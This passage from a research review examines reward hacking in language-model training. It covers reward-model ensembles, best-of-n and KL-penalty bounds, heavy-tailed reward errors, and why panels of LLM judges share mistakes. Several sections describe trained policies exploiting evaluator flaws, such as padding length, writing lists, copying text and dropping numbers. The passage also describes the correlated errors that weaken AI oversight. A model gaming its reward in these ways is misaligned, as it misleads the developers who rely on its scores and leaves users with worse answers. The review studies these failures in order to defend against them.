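| Single reward model, on average | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |
| Pretraining ensemble, median | 71.5 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |

At the largest size, an ensemble of five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model had a win rate 2 points higher than a single reward model. With five separately pretrained models, the gain was 4.7 points. This fits the earlier arithmetic of family errors. The order was the same on the assistant task, with 77.9% for the single model, 80.5% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 81.6% for the pretraining ensemble, but the gap between the two ensembles was only 1.1 points.

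The aggregation rule mattered less. At XL size, the best and worst rules for a pretraining ensemble were 1.7 points apart, and the plain mean did best. The more cautious rules did slightly better only at the smallest size, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that variance between members was a bigger problem. Model size mattered more than either choice. Five large models with separate pretraining did about as well as one XL model (85.0% against 85.3%), although together they have more parameters.

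Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward much more strongly than choosing among 64 summaries does. As the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the average score T5-XXL gave the Reddit summaries fell by 1.39 points with a single base-size reward model and by 0.45 with a pretraining ensemble of base-size models. There was no such fall with pretraining ensembles of the two larger sizes.

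T5-XXL is a questionable judge of this because it learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it can miss hacks for the same reason they do. The researchers repeated the evaluation for the XL models with a prompted language model, PaLM 2, that had not seen the preference data. PaLM 2 also preferred the results of ensembles to those of single models, but it detected more reward hacking than T5-XXL did, and win rates fell as policies moved further from their starting point.

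On the factuality task, ensembles helped little and separate pretraining made hardly any difference. Every reward model there gave high scores to the simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues searched the trained policies' outputs for patterns that were absent from the starting models and the preference data. They then measured these patterns during training with pretraining ensembles that used the mean and with the ensembles' individual members.

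In the assistant task, about half of the policy's answers were lists after training, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. The share was about the same among preferred and rejected responses, so these counts don't show that annotators preferred lists.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest string of text they shared with the post. In this case, the preferred summaries in the comparisons were already slightly longer and copied slightly more than the rejected ones, and training greatly amplified these differences. In the factuality task, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which avoids numerical errors but gives the reader less information.

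The ensembles did not guard against this kind of drift because their members failed to disagree about outputs unlike their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by citing earlier work, which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between the classes they learned to separate but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy's outputs away from that boundary, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

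A small invented calculation shows why cautious rules don't help much here. Suppose all five members have learned to slightly favor longer summaries, adding 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters. These slopes may be reasonable within the range of lengths that annotators saw. Outside it, the mean keeps rising by 1.0 per 100 characters, the mean minus the standard deviation by 0.86, and the minimum by 0.8. The members differ in how much they reward length, but they all reward it, so the policy gains by writing more under each of these rules. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ does eventually make the score fall with length, but only after 5,000 extra characters.

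Separate pretraining reduced this problem but did not remove it. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and sampled from the same text collection, and the reward models then learned from the same comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models can also take on values from the models they start from.

### Why Coste and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion

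The two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. Ensembles beat single reward models in both, but a fine-tuning ensemble alone did not reliably prevent hacking during reinforcement learning in either. The experiments differ most in what could count as an error. Coste and colleagues took both their training labels and their measure of quality from one reference model. If that model overrated lists, a policy that wrote more of them had by definition improved. The ensemble could correct only the errors that arose because its small members fitted the reference model imperfectly or because labels were flipped at random. Different members are likely to make different errors of this kind, which is the favourable case for averaging.

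Eisenstein and colleagues used human-labelled data, which reflects any habits and shortcuts the annotators had. They found the lists, the copying and the missing numbers by examining the outputs themselves instead of relying on a score.

The amount of training differed too. Coste and colleagues tracked score and KL divergence during each run, which usually lasted 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, roughly until it converged. They point out that a policy midway through a run may not have reached the highest score possible at that distance from the starting model, so it may not have exploited the evaluator as fully as it could.

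Differences in member size and label noise may explain why studies disagree about aggregation rules. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for taking the minimum score or penalizing variance when members had 44 million parameters and a quarter of the labels were flipped, conditions that make members vary a lot. Eisenstein and colleagues found a slight advantage for cautious rules with their smallest members and none with their largest. Cautious rules seem to help when members are weak or labels are noisy, and otherwise the mean is a sensible default.

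### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

Much of the later work tries to get the benefit of an ensemble without the extra computation. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, found that four reward models of about 1 billion parameters each took four times as long to train as a single model and 4.04 times as long to score responses. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) avoids most of this extra computation by putting three output layers on one shared model. In its tests, quality declined less than with a single reward model, but the tests again used a larger reward model to measure quality.

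*RewardUQ* compares output layers, adapters and two other methods on accuracy and on how well they estimate their own uncertainty. No method was best in every case, and the size and earlier training of the base model mattered most. Ensembles of output layers did poorly on a general-purpose language model and much better on one that other developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, while adapters depended less on the starting model. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method best resists reward hacking. Its main recommendation is to start from a model already tuned for scoring, which makes every ensemble member more accurate but also gives them all any errors that model has.

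Fu and Xue build variety into a single model by copying parts of a language model into eight "experts". One expert is always active, while the other seven specialise in different inputs. After training the model on preferences, they combine the experts' weights into one ordinary reward model, with the always-active expert contributing 75%. Training takes about twice as long as for a standard reward model, but scoring takes no longer.

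Fu and Xue varied how many of the seven specialised experts were active at a time during this training. In their reinforcement learning tests, policies trained on the merged models with four or six active experts generally got higher scores from a 13-billion-parameter reference model than policies trained with weight averaging or a four-member ensemble. The advantage was modest when another language model compared the final answers. With six active experts, the policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble's mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. It beat the policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty by wider margins, which again suggests that the mean is hard to improve on. The reference model's scores still peaked and then fell. That model was also trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed some of the reward hacking.

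*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes reducing reward hacking by weighting an ensemble's members according to their quality and correlations, but its experiments are only a proof of concept. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members share a bias, the policy resulting from a growing ensemble converges to the one that is best for the biased average.

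None of this overturns what Eisenstein and colleagues found, although it greatly reduces the resources needed for partial protection. A more demanding test would use evaluators from different developers and measure quality without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) comes close, though its evaluators are prompted language models, not reward models trained on shared preferences. It trained a policy on school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four models from different families, including the policy itself, gave to "Yes" when judging each solution. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising.

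## What optimisation does with the errors that remain

Researchers had often seen a policy's score keep rising while the quality of its answers fell, but using human labels to measure quality throughout optimisation would have cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, much as Coste and colleagues later did for ensembles. This reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and then optimised policies against them. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the reference model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

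Two short formulas fitted the curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in quality was about

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \ \text{ for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it later declines. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the decline. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance, though the researchers compared only two policy sizes. Since the reference model defined quality, the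 experiment left out any mistakes in human judgment itself.

### Why search finds the overrated responses

An invented example produces the same curve. Suppose the qualities of a model's ordinary responses are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and the evaluator scores them all correctly. One response in a thousand is of a flawed type that has a quality of 0 but gets a score of 10. The evaluator's average error is then 0.01 points, which few accuracy tests would detect. The table shows the results of best-of-n selection with this evaluator.

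| n | Chance that a flawed response wins | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 7.57 | 7.41 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.12 | 7.17 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.26 | 2.94 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

A flawed response wins whenever the sample contains one, so how often the output is flawed depends on how many responses the developer draws. The table would be the same if all five evaluators made this error, but if only one did, a flawed response would have a mean score of 2 and would almost never win.

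Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, they prove that under best-of-n, with some standard assumptions, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. A developer who has both scores and reliable quality measurements for a sample of responses can therefore look for a single peak and stop increasing n there.

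Ordinary random noise does not produce the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores one point higher is better on average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

points. With a variance of 1 for both, that is half a point. Cutting the error variance to 0.3, the limit for a large ensemble in the earlier table, raises it to 0.77. More search always helps in this case, and averaging makes each extra point of score worth more. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause. They attribute most of it to responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, the same weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues later found in ensembles.

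Search can find such errors without drawing thousands of samples or changing any weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system whose developers optimised its prompt against a language-model judge. After one revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

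### A limit on overstatement for the best of K candidates

Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how far an ensemble overrates the response it selects. For best-of-n with $K$ candidate responses to one prompt, let $R$ be the highest mean score and $q$ the quality of the response that received it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R - q] \;\le\; b + \sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

The prompt offset $b$ is how much the ensemble overrates responses to this prompt on average. The rest of the mean score's error, $\bar e$, averages zero over the candidate distribution, and $v$ limits its spread.

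The main assumption is that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda \bar e}] \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every number $\lambda$. Statisticians call such errors sub-Gaussian, and very large ones are about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance $v$. The value of $v$ can't be below the variance of $\bar e$, but can equal it when the errors are normal. The candidates must also come from a fixed distribution, though their errors don't have to be independent of each other.

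The proof is short. The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates, and for any positive $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max \bar e_k]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \max \bar e_k}\big] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \bar e_k}\big] \le K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max \bar e_k] \le \ln K/\lambda + \lambda v/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. A similar argument shows that the chosen response is worse than the best of the $K$ candidates by at most $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average.

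The next table applies the limit to the earlier example, in which one evaluator has error variance 1 and the shared part is 0.3. It assumes normal errors and no prompt offset.

| Evaluators | $v$ | K = 16 | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 1.85 | 2.61 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.66 | 2.35 |

With 16 candidates, replacing one evaluator with an unlimited number lowers the limit from 2.35 to 1.29. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 16 raises it back to 2.35, which cancels the ensemble's gain. In general, an ensemble equivalent to $J_{\text{eff}}$ independent evaluators has the same limit with about $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates as one evaluator has with $K$. Here $J_{\text{eff}}$ is 3.33, and $16^{3.33}$ is roughly 10,000.

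These figures are ceilings, and the actual overstatement may be much lower. If quality is also normal with variance 1 and independent of the errors, the single evaluator with 16 candidates overrates the chosen response by 1.25 on average, and the unlimited ensemble with 10,000 candidates overrates it by 1.01. The average quality of the chosen response rises from 1.25 with the single evaluator to 3.38 with the ensemble, so the larger search is worthwhile. The ceiling matters more when errors depend on the kind of response, because the larger search may then not improve quality.

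In tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found the limit loose. With one or two evaluators, the largest error among the candidates averaged between 18% and 53% of the figure they calculated from the formula. Ensembles also reduced overstatement more than they improved the choice of response. With 32 candidates from each of two small language models, going from one evaluator to four cut overstatement by 33% and 46%, but the quality lost relative to the best candidate by only 10% and 16%. Those tests used a separate reward model as the measure of true quality. On school mathematics problems with known answers, five evaluators selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single evaluators (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The model writing those answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

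### When the search learns from earlier scores

Many searches use the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next. The limit still holds for these searches if each new candidate's error averages zero and satisfies the same tail condition, given the search's full history so far. This is hard to satisfy. For example, if all the evaluators overrate long answers, the search proposes more of them once a few have scored well, and the new candidates' errors then average well above zero. The value of $v$ measured on the original candidates no longer applies to the new ones.

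Reinforcement learning adapts in this way at every update, and Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated policy training can break their condition. A developer cannot detect this problem from the scores alone, since they also prove that detecting shared error requires outside information.

### How the KL penalty changes the cost of an error

For reinforcement learning, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* analyses the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, where the policy weights each response's old probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ ($\lambda$ is again the strength of the penalty). Writing the score as quality plus error, $r = q + \varepsilon$, splits the factor in two:

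$$\pi_{r}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{q(y)/\lambda}\,e^{\varepsilon(y)/\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{q}(y)\,e^{\varepsilon(y)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\pi_q$ is the policy that training on true quality would have produced. Training on the flawed score multiplies the weight $\pi_q$ gives each response by $e^{\varepsilon/\lambda}$.

Suppose the right policy would produce a certain type of flawed answer once in a thousand responses, and the score overrates that type by 2 points. The trained policy produces it 0.7% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 5.2% with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 96% with $\lambda = 0.2$. Doubling the error has the same effect on the multiplier as halving $\lambda$.

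The multiplier grows exponentially with the reward error and with $1/\lambda$. The paper describes the resulting loss of quality as growing exponentially too, but if quality has a lower limit, the loss levels off once the policy produces little except the overrated type.

The paper also shows that the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of true quality times the root-mean-square error on the starting model's responses. In the worst case the constant is $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $B$ is the largest absolute value a score can take. For scores between −1 and 1, it is 7.4 when $\lambda = 1$ and nearly 5 billion when $\lambda = 0.1$. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing when the penalty is weak, even if the reward model is accurate on average before training.

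Suppose a developer draws reward models independently from some population, such as all the training runs that differ only in their random seed, and trains a policy on their mean score. If the population's errors average zero on every response, the policy's quality approaches that of the right policy as the ensemble grows. The same inequality bounds the remaining gap, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ reward models, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the errors do not average zero, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased mean. For example, if every reward model overrates the flawed type by 2 points, a policy trained on an unlimited ensemble would still produce that type 96% of the time at $\lambda = 0.2$.

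These are theorems about exact optima, and the paper includes no experiments on reward hacking or ensembles. In its experiments on summarisation and safety, three common training methods gained substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence, while best-of-n came close to it. Actual policies may therefore exploit errors less fully than the formula predicts.

The paper also describes a large error that preference training would not detect. Suppose annotators compare refusals only with other refusals and full answers only with other full answers. Adding 5 points to the score of every refusal would not change the score difference in any comparison, so the training loss would stay the same, but the policy would refuse far more often. The comparisons don't show how refusals should score relative to full answers, so an ensemble of reward models fitted to them has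 no evidence with which to correct the error.

### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A strong KL penalty is a possible defence against errors that do more damage as a policy moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to the starting model, but its quality was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

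Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that limiting KL divergence from the original model can fail completely as a defence when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. The policy can then raise its average score without limit, with almost no KL divergence, by producing an extremely overrated response on rare occasions and otherwise behaving as before.

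Suppose the chance that the starting model's response scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy could produce responses scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, which raises its average score by more than 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Or it could produce responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, which also raises the average by more than 10 points, but at a divergence of only about 0.0003. If scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1, a rise of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50. When the extreme scores in the heavy-tailed case come from error, the policy gains reward with almost no change in the average quality of its responses.

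Such policies exist whenever the tail is heavy, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They then used an adversarial search for the highest-scoring text they could find. Producing the best result 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the dangerous case, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

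Light-tailed error does not guarantee that optimisation improves quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty leads to ever higher quality if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, only middling responses have noisy scores, so selecting for extreme scores favours middling responses with large positive errors over excellent responses with accurate scores. They think some dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

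Averaging does not turn heavy tails into light ones. If ten evaluators have independent errors that each exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, one error above $10t$ is enough to push their mean above $t$. For large $t$ this happens with probability of about $1/(100t^3)$, a hundred times less often than with one evaluator, but the tail has the same shape and the theorem still applies. Capping each evaluator's score prevents this failure, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap distorts the goal where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

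## Panels of language-model judges, and why their errors coincide

Reward models trained on the same comparisons have an obvious reason to make the same mistakes. Language-model judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, even though their developers used different data and training methods. A panel of these judges still usually does better than a typical judge on its own.

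### How a panel votes

Each judge on a panel gets the same instructions and the same answer to assess, and gives its verdict without seeing the others'. The panel's verdict is the majority vote if the judges answer "correct" or "incorrect", and the average if they give scores from 1 to 5.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues argued for this method in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), when most developers used GPT-4 as their only judge. Their panel had three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Together, the three cost between a seventh and an eighth as much to run as GPT-4. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human annotators'. The table shows the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

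| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions. It also came closer than GPT-4 to a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. Some of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, because telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel's.

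Panels also reduce the effect of judges favouring their own answers. On one set of harder questions, every model that served as a judge got its highest marks from itself. Voting works well against this kind of error because it is specific to each member, so in a panel of three the other two judges can outvote it.

### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* examines how much it helps to add judges to a panel. Its nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies that the man is playing an instrument but leaves open whether he is on a stage.

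The study took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, split equally among items on which people had disagreed a little, a moderate amount and a lot. Each item had 100 human labels, and the most common label counted as correct. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judges instead chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. In a fourth test, they chose the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

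On the first dataset, MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31) by the effective-number formula. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96.

The study also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. It measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then simulated judges that made the same errors at the same rates but independently of one another. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real one. The simulation allowed for some shared difficulty by giving every judge higher error rates on contested items, but this accounted for only 6.8% of the gap. Shared difficulty may explain more, because human disagreement is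 an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51 items, the judges agreed on the same wrong label. About half of the mistakes on these items came from answering "contradiction" too readily.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
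|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote, % right | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy, % right | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene method, % right | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge, % right | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Expected from independent judges, % right | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

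Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' answers barely affected the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the error correlation on MNLI, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped either. Accuracy weighting gives more weight to judges that did well on other items with known labels. The Dawid–Skene method needs no known labels, because it infers each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement across the panel. This is risky when judges share errors, since a judge that often makes the same mistakes as the others can look reliable. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. A third method, which set weights according to the correlations, closed 21% of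 the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

The tests do not establish the study's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. The majority was wrong on 280 MNLI items, but at least one judge was right on 229 of them. A rule for identifying when to trust a dissenter could therefore recover many of these items. The methods tested use fixed weights or a fixed profile of mistakes for each judge, so they help little if the judge worth trusting changes from item to item.

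### Better than the average judge, but often not the best

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, calculated from their individual error rates. The panel scored 72.0%, which was 4.5 points above that average but only 0.2 points above the best judge, Qwen3-32B. On the other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. On MNLI, using the panel would therefore have been better on average than picking one judge at random, but the gain would have been too small to justify the extra cost for a developer who already knew which judge was best.

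Both results follow from majority voting. The majority corrects a judge that makes an unusual mistake, which helps the weaker members most, but it also overrules a judge that is right when most of the others are wrong. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 842 items and the panel on 777, so the panel must have been wrong on at least 65 items that Claude got right. If the other judges had erred independently, they would seldom have formed a wrong majority against Claude.

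Adding a judge can lower a panel's accuracy. On MNLI, dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6). For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone led to some improvement.

The panel of three small models did better than its best member on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the chatbot ranking. On the first two, the best member was only slightly ahead of the second-best, so a small gain from voting was enough to pass it. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku was well ahead of the other two, and the panel fell just short of it.

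*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) also reports a panel that no single judge could beat. The researchers gave seven models three prompts each and had the resulting 21 judges check facts about products, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the majority matched the final labels 95.0% of the time. That figure favours the panel, because the panel helped to set the labels. For 89% of products, the majority agreed with the label that the researchers' software had assigned. The researchers accepted those labels and had an expert check only a sample of 400, of which the expert overturned 3%.

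Identifying the best judge requires labelled examples, and the best judge can change with the task. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Picking the winner on the same items used to score it also slightly inflates its score, though almost certainly by less than 6.5 points. Without labels, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge.

A developer who has labels can also choose judges that complement each other. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* starts with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges out of 32 and replaces at most two members with weaker but less similar ones. This raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points on every dataset. The paper chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

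### How people compare

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared the nine judges with simulated human panels, which it made by drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each item at random and treating them as the votes of ten annotators. These human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of models was worth.

The comparison may overstate how independent people are. It draws human labels at random for each item, which erases the habits of individual annotators, so two people with the same quirk cannot show up as correlated. It also treats the most common human label as the truth, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. A higher effective number does not mean that each person is more accurate. Contested items cannot fully explain the models' low effective number, because the nine judges had an effective number of only 2.67 even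 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Another way to compare judges and people is to measure how well a panel reproduces the range of human opinion. If 60 out of 100 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, an ideal panel would split in the same proportions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* finds that 32 judges did this about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels on the same three datasets. Four people per item would therefore have done better than the whole panel. In another test, which asked whether online comments were toxic, a different panel of 32 matched only 1.5 human labels.

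### A replication with numerical estimates

All these datasets depend at least partly on human opinion about the right answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found much the same pattern with rough estimates of quantities that have a true value. They asked 15 open models to estimate 529 quantities and measured the errors in powers of ten. The models' average errors on each question correlated with one another at about 0.65, after allowing for a few extreme questions. All 15 tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

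Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case, because its repeated answers were wrong in nearly the same way. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams drawn from each model alone. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Most of these models were small, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

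### What evaluators inherit from a base model

Evaluators can share errors when developers build them from the same language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* studies ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. The Gemma-based models more strongly favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based models more strongly favoured words about individual achievement and choice, such as "success" and "freedom".

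Those ten models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained new reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference in values shrank during the first third of training and then persisted. With a second dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after as many comparisons. The preference must come from the base models, because the same difference appeared in the probabilities they gave to these words before any preference training.

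A developer who builds five reward models on one base should therefore expect all five to inherit its leanings. Changing the random seed for the final training does not prevent this, which fits the earlier finding that separately pretrained models made better ensembles. Mixing Llama, Gemma and Qwen should add variety, but this is an inference, because the study did not combine any reward models and most of its evidence concerns one-word answers. It also isn't clear that the combined judgment would be more correct. Averaging a model that leans towards freedom with one that leans towards love produces a compromise between two sets of values, and any leaning that all the bases share would remain.

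### Why better models make more similar mistakes

Using different base models and developers did not make the nine judges' errors independent. On MNLI, the error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and averaged 0.39 for judges from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.603).

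Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this on a much larger scale. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer, using only multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This keeps accurate models from looking similar merely because they are usually right.

| Collection of questions | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | If wrong answers were random |
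|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models with the same developer or architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on these, even when they shared neither. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to this agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5 points.

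Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and their wrong answers would match by chance on a third of that 4%. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 75% of questions, $\kappa$ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into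 five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity was higher among more accurate models.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. As models improve, flawed questions could make up a growing share of their remaining errors, which would make good models look more alike. But Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

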